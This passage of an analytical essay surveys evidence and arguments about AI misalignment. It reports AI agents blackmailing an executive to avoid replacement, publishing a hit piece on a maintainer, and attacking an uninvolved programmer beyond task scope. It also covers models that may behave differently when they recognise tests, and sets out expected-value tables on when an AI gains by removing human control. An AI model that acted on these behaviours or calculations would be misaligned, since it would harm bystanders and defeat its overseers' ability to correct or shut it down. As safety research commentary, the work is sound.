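A variation on the scenario could help to separate these explanations, as hidden punishment did in the Zurich experiment. Alex would learn of the affair only after its own replacement had become irreversible. Exposing the executive would then no longer help it survive, so a model that exposed him anyway would be acting out of spite, playing a part, or perhaps trying to protect someone else from him.

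A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by the company's researchers (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), described four further failures in leading models acting as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, mislabelling, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. Only coaching whistleblowers resembles acting against a wrongdoer, but somebody can report misconduct to stop it without wanting anyone to suffer.

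### Changing a model's "anger" and "desperation"

The emotion research gives better evidence about motives because the researchers changed the model's internal activity and then observed its behaviour. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and related states, then fed the stories back into the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity characteristic of each one. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model worked, which is called steering. "Anger" here means a pattern of activity that influences what the model does, and Anthropic does not conclude that the model feels anything.

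An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time across a set of scenarios like the one with Alex. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Pushing "calm" in the opposite direction produced outbursts such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH." Weakening "nervous" also led to more blackmail, as though the model had lost an inhibition. The version Anthropic released rarely blackmails anyone.

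A moderate increase in "anger" led to more blackmail, but with a large increase the model revealed the affair to the entire company. That destroyed its leverage, because the executive no longer had anything to gain by keeping the system running. This is the closest result to retribution in these experiments, since the model harmed someone at the expense of its own interests.

The researchers had to amplify the pattern artificially to get this result. The result suggests that the model has learned how very angry people behave, including their willingness to hurt themselves to hurt someone else, and that this knowledge can influence its actions. We don't know whether threats or mistreatment alone would ever raise "anger" that far.

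The "desperate" pattern seems to matter more when nobody is steering the model. It spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal once the model resumed sending ordinary emails. It also rose after each failed attempt at programming tasks whose requirements the model could not meet, and strengthening it made the model cheat more often. Nobody had wronged the model in those tasks, so the pattern probably contributes to blackmail as pressure to find a way out by any means, rather than as a grievance.

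These patterns mostly follow the current text. When Claude writes a story, they temporarily track the characters' emotions and may then return to representing Claude's own. A grudge would have to last longer, although an AI agent that keeps notes could record a grievance and carry it from one day to the next.

The "angry" pattern can also rise in response to wrongs against other people. It rose when a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, lower-income people with high-spending habits. Similarly, the men in Zurich paid to punish trustees who had cheated a bystander. But a rise in "angry" while a model processes a harmful request may lead to no more than a refusal.

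### Stories about hostile machines

According to Anthropic, the emotion patterns come largely from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, most of it written by humans. Later training, which teaches the model to behave as an assistant, affects when the patterns appear. Human writing includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail to such stories.

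Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled study of whether text of this kind makes models worse. They compared language models that differed only in how much writing about AI they were trained on. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Extra documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misbehaviour, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

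This is good evidence that models imitate what people write about AI, but it doesn't show whether they also imitate how people treat those who have wronged them. Tice and colleagues varied the amount of writing about AI, not about human revenge, and measured misalignment in general, not retaliation. The best evidence that models also imitate human revenge is still the steering experiment with "anger", in which the behaviour came from a pattern the model had learned by representing human characters.

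Better examples also seem to help larger models. Anthropic trained Claude on a small set of conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. This reduced the rate of "agentic misalignment", the company's name for conduct such as the blackmail, to zero on its tests, even though the tests required the model to act for itself using software tools and the conversations involved only advice. Training on documents about the company's written principles for Claude, and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems, also worked surprisingly well.

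A deep-seated drive to survive would presumably be harder to remove than this. The result makes more sense if the model had been playing a character and the new training changed its idea of how that character behaves. This interpretation suggests that a model can write a vengeful paragraph without having a lasting desire for revenge. But it also means that a model's conduct could depend on which character a situation happens to evoke.

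Training can also make a model's character worse. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning (further training) a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. In the best-known example, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it went on to say that AI should enslave humans, although nobody had threatened or insulted it. If the statement reflected a motive at all, that motive was hostility to humans as a group, which is closer to group-specific spite than to retribution.

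*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that emergent misalignment affects a model's answers to a broad range of questions, but some more than others. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which answers would be misaligned afterwards. This suggests that fine-tuning partly brings out tendencies the model already had, perhaps including one to imitate science-fiction villains. However, misaligned answers to questions are weak evidence of what a model would do with real power.

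### The Matplotlib incident

In early 2026, an AI agent appeared to retaliate against a person who had rejected its code. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, submitted a change to Matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The agent then researched his background and published an article attacking his character, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's article, in which the agent complained that Shambaugh had decided that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping.

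The sequence of events fits retribution for an ordinary editorial decision. But in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh wrote that the agent was trying to damage his reputation and "shame me into accepting its changes". If he is right, the agent was still pursuing its original task and attacked him to get its code accepted. The post could also be an imitation of the angry articles people sometimes write about someone who rejected their work.

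The agent's later conduct would help to settle this, since an agent concerned only with its code should lose interest in Shambaugh once another maintainer accepts the change. It is also uncertain how much the agent decided for itself. Shambaugh said its owner was unknown, and the AI Incident Database lists it only as having "allegedly" published the post. 404 Media warned that people were overhyping AI agents, citing Moltbook, a social network for agents where much of the activity clearly came from humans. If somebody told MJ Rathbun to retaliate, the incident is mainly evidence about that person's motives, although the attack on Shambaugh would have been the same.

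### An attack on an uninvolved programmer

In July 2026, an AI system attacked someone who had no dispute with it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what advanced models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team detected unusual data transfers during a routine test on 28 July. Some of the AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations.

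In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off, so these runs do not represent ordinary use.

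The maintainer had no connection with the test and had neither wronged nor threatened Mythos 5, but offered a possible route to the data. During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it believed that, the incident would be a dangerous mistake, but little evidence of how the model treats people it knows to be real.

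In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined this possibility at AISI using simulated versions of the incident. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

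With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every observed run. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

An explicit prohibition had much more effect. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, the model attacked in only three of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues still find this concerning, because a clear instruction ought to have worked every time. The contrast suggests that the rules of the task influenced Mythos 5 more than the prospect of somebody being hurt, which fits plain pursuit of a task better than hostility.

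The model's reasoning supports the same conclusion. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant might have the same file. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which concluded that the maintainer was simulated and that it was therefore acceptable to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

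Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and tested eight recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI to find out whether the problem was limited to one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason for not attacking |
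|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
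| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 scored 0%, but it mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. GPT-6 Astra also scored 0%, but its score is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might behave differently if it thought they were real.

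Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from better detection of tests.

The same difficulty affects results on newer models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the company's figures for Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where it treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. They found strong signs of this in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the company gives little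 or no estimate of how much better or worse this awareness makes the model behave. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

### From present models to a superintelligence

It is reasonable to learn from these models because a superintelligence could acquire similar habits if developers build it by similar methods, first training it to predict human writing and then rewarding it for completing tasks. Mythos 5 is also a real example of a system that could identify what its users wanted but did something else.

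Greater ability might also make bad conduct more common. Attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this may be partly because practical barriers stopped the weaker models. A superintelligence would face fewer such barriers.

Even if AI systems behave better on average, the most capable ones might not be safer. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model at the time, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to an experienced mountain guide, whose skill lets climbers go to more dangerous places.

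The results vary too much between models to show a fixed tendency in intelligent machines. Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60% of its runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Unless nearly all of that difference arose because the models knew they were being tested, the details of training matter a great deal. Small interventions, such as one sentence about mistakes in a game or a small set of conversations about ethics, have also had large effects. Developers may therefore be able to correct such behaviour long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

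Blackmail and public shaming are useful to an agent that depends on people's decisions, such as an email assistant facing replacement. A superintelligence that already controlled the computers it ran on would have no need to threaten an executive. We can infer little from the simulations about what it would do instead, because they all involve systems that humans can still switch off.

Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a model that behaves perfectly may have recognised the test, as a superintelligence probably would. A single model that attacks an innocent person shows that present methods can produce such a system. Bad behaviour can also mislead, if the model acts badly because it has correctly concluded that nobody in the test is real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating it as important evidence, partly because some models say they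 are in a simulation even when they are in real use.

The evidence is also stronger for determined pursuit of a task than for revenge. Present models can imitate angry retaliation, but in the clearest example researchers had to amplify a pattern inside the model to produce it. Developers have good reason to train such behaviour away. They have much less freedom to remove the determined pursuit of tasks, because it makes AI agents useful. If a future system inherits a dangerous motive from today's models, that motive is therefore more likely to be determination to complete a task, which led Mythos 5 to attack a stranger, than a desire for revenge.

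## Does almost any goal give an AI reason to seek power over humans?

Many researchers fear that an AI could harm people without malice while pursuing an ordinary goal, as Mythos 5 did, but on a far larger scale. They think power over humans would help with almost any goal, so an AI capable of getting that power would have a reason to try.

### From a chess robot to a catastrophe

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Being turned off would stop it from winning games, and having more computers could help it win more.

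Omohundro expected any goal-driven system to have six drives: to improve itself, to be rational, to preserve its utility function (its ranking of outcomes), to prevent counterfeit utility, to protect itself, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Counterfeit utility is success that exists only in the system's own records, as when a chess robot edits its tally of wins instead of winning. By "drives" Omohundro meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *The Veto Variable*).

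Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in the same paper as the orthogonality thesis. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He named self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI that wanted only to count the grains of sand on Boracay could benefit from all five. For example, it would have a reason to keep its present goal, because it would stop counting if its developers gave it a new one.

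The orthogonality thesis does not specify which goals an AI will have, but instrumental convergence predicts what the AI might do whatever its goals are. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that survival, information, resources and better thinking can all count as forms of power, because each makes an agent better able to achieve its goals.

Joseph Carlsmith put power at the centre of a complete argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and assigned a probability to each premise. His six premises, as Thorstad (2026) summarises them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, run as follows:

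1. By 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
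6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.

"Powerful" here means better than the best humans at work that brings influence, such as science, military or political strategy, engineering and persuasion. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which compares its claims with Carlsmith's, adds that some systems would have to know that they are AI systems and whether they are being trained or used. A system without that awareness could hardly plan how to keep people from switching it off.

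In Carlsmith's version, each premise assumes that the earlier ones hold. Someone who gave each premise an 80% probability on that assumption would put the chance of catastrophe at about 26%. A person can therefore find each step likely and still think the conclusion is probably false, although a 26% chance of catastrophe would be alarming.

Instrumental convergence matters most for the third and fourth premises. If power helps with many goals, misaligned systems with any of those goals would have reason to seek it. And if power would serve almost every useful goal, developers will struggle to find a goal that is safe to give an AI.

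### A small shutdown problem

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally about why an AI would seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an AI's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward attached to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They asked which actions are optimal for most ways of attaching rewards to states.

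Suppose an AI can either let its developers shut it down or stay on. Shutdown leads to one end state, which the AI can never leave. If it stays on, it can choose among three other permanent end states, such as running a laboratory, a farm or a shipping company. The AI cares only about the reward of the state where it ends up, because it will stay there forever.

We know nothing about this AI's goal, so we draw the four rewards at random from the same distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is one of the four, and the AI must stay on to reach the other three, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. We don't assume that the AI fears death or enjoys power.

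The shape of the distribution makes no difference. Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any assignment of rewards, rearranging it in every possible way, and comparing how many rearrangements favour each option. For example, if the rewards are 9, 5, 4 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of these, and staying on is better in the other 18.

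The result becomes more lopsided as the AI's options increase. If an AI that stays on has 99 end states available, staying on would be best 99% of the time. Turner and colleagues use the example of the video game Pac-Man, where a player about to meet a ghost can reach thousands of outcomes by turning away, but only a "game over" screen by going on. Turning away is better under most ways of rewarding the game's states, including ones unrelated to its usual score.

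Their theorem also concerns power, which they define as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. If each outcome's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, an AI that accepts shutdown can expect 1/2, the average of a single draw. An AI that stays on can pick the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. Staying on therefore counts as seeking power, even if the AI has no interest in anyone else.

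The definition of power does not guarantee that most goals favor gaining it. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where, with rewards drawn evenly, the move that gives the agent more power is the best one for only a third of goals. Power is an average over goals, so an option can provide more of it without being the best choice for most of them.

The theorem covers agents that choose perfectly in a world with a limited number of states. The shutdown result also requires the agent to care about its long-run average reward. An AI that cared only about its next step would have no reason to stay on for the sake of later choices. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but caution that trained systems rarely behave optimally and that they have not proved a superintelligence would seek power.

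### Goals that come from training

Drawing the rewards at random made sense in the small problem only because we knew nothing about the AI's goal. Developers know more than that, and they can reward an AI for shutting down whenever they ask, which would give shutdown the 9 by design. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people who build AI usually try to specify a good reward, and that some rearrangements may be much more likely in practice than others.

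Thorstad shows that we can learn little about a particular agent by counting the rearrangements of its values that favour an outcome. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped those two numbers, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he came close to being a robber. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but barely changes his chance of committing one.

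The result of counting also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Thorstad imagines that developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an AI can enter but never leave. If Dreamland had 97 end states in the small shutdown problem, an AI with a random goal would go there 97% of the time. It seems absurd that developers could make AI safe just by adding enough harmless states. The natural explanation is that an intelligent agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, including in the original argument that most goals would lead an AI to avoid shutdown.

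A defender of the theorem can reply that running a laboratory and running a farm are really different, while the states of Dreamland are not really different from one another. That seems like common sense to me, but it replaces the count with a judgement about which differences the AI would care about, and we can't make that judgement without knowing something about its goals.

Even so, many different goals can fit the same training, as in the grim-trigger example. Clark describes how Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the theorem in 2023 by considering only goals consistent with an AI's training instead of all possible goals. They argue that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. Their result is also theoretical, and it assumes that the AI learns a goal and reasons from it. Turner himself has since argued that trained systems do not generally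 aim at reward.

A real chance to take control of the world would be a new situation for an AI. Developers cannot repeatedly let it seize power and correct it after each attempt, so they have to rely on what it learned from smaller temptations.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Thorstad's main objection would hold even if the theorem described real AI systems perfectly. He distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate. The first is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power. The third and strongest is that many would pursue it to an extent that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

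Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money, few would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. He thinks almost nobody tries partly because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

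Carlsmith's conclusion requires AI agents that would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power. Thorstad holds that nobody has shown that many AI systems would do this. Showing that they would be misaligned is not enough, because almost any AI will be misaligned to some degree. For example, a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have a goal its developers did not intend, but it would threaten nobody. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else enough to outweigh everything humans would lose.

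People who expect such systems often cite training failures. An agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, later collected keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials.

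Thorstad thinks that the real examples come from very simple systems, and that a language model is much less likely to make such mistakes because it understands what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already old by 2026, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

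The model understood the request better than Russell's machine does, but Mythos 5 shows that understanding a request does not guarantee good conduct. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about fairness, and an AI would show the same restraint only if its training had made it care about fairness too.

The bank example also overlooks how few power-seeking AIs it would take to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns only some misaligned systems. Societies can live with a few bank robbers because no robber is stronger than the police. If one AI were far more capable than everyone trying to stop it, the good behaviour of all the others might not help. Thorstad has shown that the usual arguments do not establish that catastrophic ambition would be widespread among AIs, but it could be very dangerous even if it were rare.

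He objects that Turner and colleagues argue for a different conclusion. An AI that avoids shutdown keeps its ability to pursue its goals, whatever they are, and it might use that ability to save the whales or benefit humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it.

### What random desires would predict

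Thorstad doubts that an AI's goals would resemble random draws. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that they would. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we sample at random from all possible desires, and looks for choices she would be more likely to make than if she chose at random.

He finds that Sia would be biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, greater intelligence, new technology or resources as such, and concludes that we should not give better than even odds to Sia choosing any of them.

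This is consistent with the small shutdown problem, where staying on was best three times out of four, because the advantage there came from having a choice rather than from survival itself. Shutdown is as likely to be better than running the farm as it is to be worse, and the same is true for the laboratory and the shipping company. Staying on is usually best because the AI can choose whichever of the three it likes most. If it would instead end up in one of the three at random, and high and low rewards are equally likely, as Gallow assumes, the chance that it prefers to stay on falls to one in two.

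The preference for certainty can count against staying alive, which usually gives an agent more choices but also a less predictable future. A random agent may love or hate a guaranteed outcome, but a mixture of outcomes usually averages to something middling, so it is less often the best option. In one of Gallow's examples with three options, Sia chooses the most predictable about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea whether the bias toward certainty or the bias toward more choices would be stronger in a given decision.

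Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI could be perfectly rational and still let its developers change its goals.

Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI that has to fetch a carton of milk as soon as possible would only delay itself by stopping to acquire advanced technology.

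In the small shutdown problem, resisting shutdown is much less likely to be worthwhile if the resistance itself lowers the AI's reward. Suppose again that each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but that resisting lowers the AI's reward by 0.25, perhaps through lost time or damage from a fight. The probability that resistance is worthwhile falls from 75% to about 50%. If resisting lowers the reward by 0.5, the probability is about 27%.

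Gallow argues that anyone who assumes resistance would have only minor downsides for a superintelligence like Sia is assuming something about her desires, because a downside is something an agent does not want. The argument works for downsides such as conflict that she dislikes. It works less well for the risk of failure, which depends on an agent's abilities as well as its desires, and a more capable AI would presumably fail less often.

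Gallow concludes that assuming a superintelligent AI's desires are random gives at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome. But the risk could still be large even if catastrophe isn't the default. Tarsney writes that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

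Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the thesis, partly in response to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including those it can only make more or less likely. He assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If one position lets an agent do everything a second position does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position expands the range of results in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

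Real choices seldom work like this, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and also predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to prefer. A version of his proof illustrates this by comparing two positions with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

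| The agent's goal | Chance of success if it can rule out one outcome | Chance of success if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome; the other three are fine | 100% | 83% |
| Achieve one good outcome; the other three are worthless | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please wants a position that protects it against the worst case, while one that is hard to please wants a position that lets it steer outcomes. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the agent. To predict which one an AI would choose, we would have to know something about what it wants. The convergence thesis was appealing because it seemed to make this knowledge unnecessary.

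The difficulty largely disappears when an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table would then succeed 100% of the time. No position could serve any goal better, and near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. The thesis is therefore most predictive for agents with a good chance of getting that much power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by trying to get it.

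It predicts much less about AI systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it carries serious risks. This helps explain why Thorstad's comparison with ordinary people is only somewhat reassuring. Most people have never had a realistic chance of ruling the world, so their lack of interest in trying is weak evidence of how an agent with that chance would behave.

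Tarsney does not claim that AI systems will take such a chance. An agent might have an intrinsic aversion to seizing power, however useful the power would be, and developers might be able to train this aversion reliably. He thinks it is unclear whether that will be difficult.

### Human control as a cost

Clark tries to avoid the argument about random goals. Whatever an AI is trying to do, the people in charge of it may stop it, change its goal or limit what it can do. If the AI expects to be less successful whenever they intervene, then, other things being equal, it would do better if they were less likely to intervene. This reasoning applies to each goal separately, so it does not depend on which goals are common.

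Suppose an AI would score 100 if nobody interfered, but there is a 10% chance that its overseers will intervene and lower its score by 60 points. Their control therefore lowers its expected score by 6 points, to 94.

An AI in this position can accept the loss, make itself so useful that people hesitate to intervene, influence the people who would decide, or remove people's ability to intervene. Clark compares these options by their chance of success, what the AI would give up to try them, what it would gain, and how badly a failed attempt would end. The table applies this method to invented numbers.

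| Response | Assumptions | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept human control | 10% chance of losing 60 points | 94 |
| Influence the overseers | Costs 1 point; 50% chance of raising the score to 98; 10% chance of a crackdown that leaves 20; otherwise no change | 87.6 |
| Remove human control while still depending on human supplies | Certain to succeed, but loses 30 points without the supplies | 70 |
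| Remove human control after becoming self-sufficient | 90% chance of scoring 100; otherwise scores 0 | 90 |
| Remove human control after becoming self-sufficient | 99% chance of scoring 100; otherwise scores 0 | 99 |

The AI has the same incentive in every row, but it does best to accept human control unless it no longer needs people and is more than 94% sure of success. Clark's method thus reaches much the same conclusion as Tarsney's proof. An AI that behaved well for years while it was weak, then rejected human control once it was strong, might have been following the same calculation all along.

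The argument applies only to an overconfident AI, one that sees no corrective value in human intervention. If the overseers also caught mistakes that would have lost the AI 8 points on average, their control would leave it 2 points better off overall, and the AI would have reason to protect that control. An AI that is unsure whether it has understood its goal may also welcome correction. Clark admits that nobody knows how common overconfident AIs will be, and that current evidence does not suggest that models automatically become overconfident as they grow more capable.

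Developers could also make shutdown itself an AI's final goal, or train an AI to stop once a result is good enough instead of maximising. Neither is a complete solution. For example, an AI with shutdown as its goal might still guard against people who could damage it permanently or turn it back on. But Omohundro spoke only of tendencies that nobody had counteracted, and these designs are ways to try to counteract them.

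Clark gave eight current models the argument's premises, without any story or technical vocabulary, to test whether they could work out the conclusion themselves. Six of the eight reached the full conclusion in most of their answers, and 60 of the 79 answers included the claim that the AI would have a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective. A superintelligence would presumably notice this reason too. Clark acknowledges that an AI could notice the reason without acting on it, and the test did not measure any model's goals.

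He makes a similar concession about the whole argument in his response to Gallow, writing that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". Hardware failures and rival AI systems also lower an AI's chances of success, and human control might matter little by comparison. A well-behaved AI gives its overseers little reason to intervene, so the effect of human control could be too small to be worth any effort to reduce.

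### Control over people who are still alive

None of these arguments shows that an AI seeking power would kill anyone. Power in Tarsney's sense does not have to come at another's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would each happily accept any of the others' suggestions, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, as when an AI wants to keep running and its developers want to turn it off. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

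An agent that values its options might also have reason to keep people around. Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans could close off possibilities by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This offers people little protection, since an AI could keep a few of them to interact with and take everything from the rest.

In Clark's argument, the AI would manage people rather than destroy them. An AI whose goal included the welfare of everyone on Earth would defeat its own purpose by killing them. It might still deceive the few hundred people able to override it, because harming them would barely change the total welfare of billions. The off switch would remain, but nobody would ever decide to use it. Clark notes that this would not work if the AI's goal counted people's control over their own government as part of their welfare, since everyone would then lose something.

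An AI that didn't care about anyone's welfare could also take control without going on to kill people. Once it had locked out its overseers and secured its own electricity, most people on Earth would pose little threat to it. Whether it let them live would depend on what it had to give up for them to survive.

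## Would an AI in control kill everyone, and what would sparing people cost it?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues that an AI that had taken control and had no interest in people would kill them. Living things contain energy and materials that the AI could use, and it would see no value in leaving them as they are.

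Living things contain little energy by a superintelligence's standards. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hasn't checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If he is right, burning every living thing on Earth would yield less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. But the AI can use both sources, and it gains from burning the biosphere as long as this yields more energy than it takes.

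An indifferent AI could also kill everyone from a distance by enclosing the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's light, which would freeze Earth. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival, which gives the AI another reason to get rid of them.

Soares claims that an AI will destroy life if it is wholly indifferent to it, and he acknowledges that predicting our deaths requires a further argument that AIs will be indifferent. He only outlines that argument, saying that making an AI care about people a tiny amount is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. His example of horses shows how much a little caring could matter. Their numbers fell dramatically after the car was invented, and those that are no longer economically useful are alive because some people like having horses around.

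### The price of Earth's sunlight

Space holds far more energy and material than Earth, so Kornetzke (2026) asks in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* why a superintelligence would risk fighting eight billion "territorial primates over one inhabited rock" when nearly everything else within its reach is empty.

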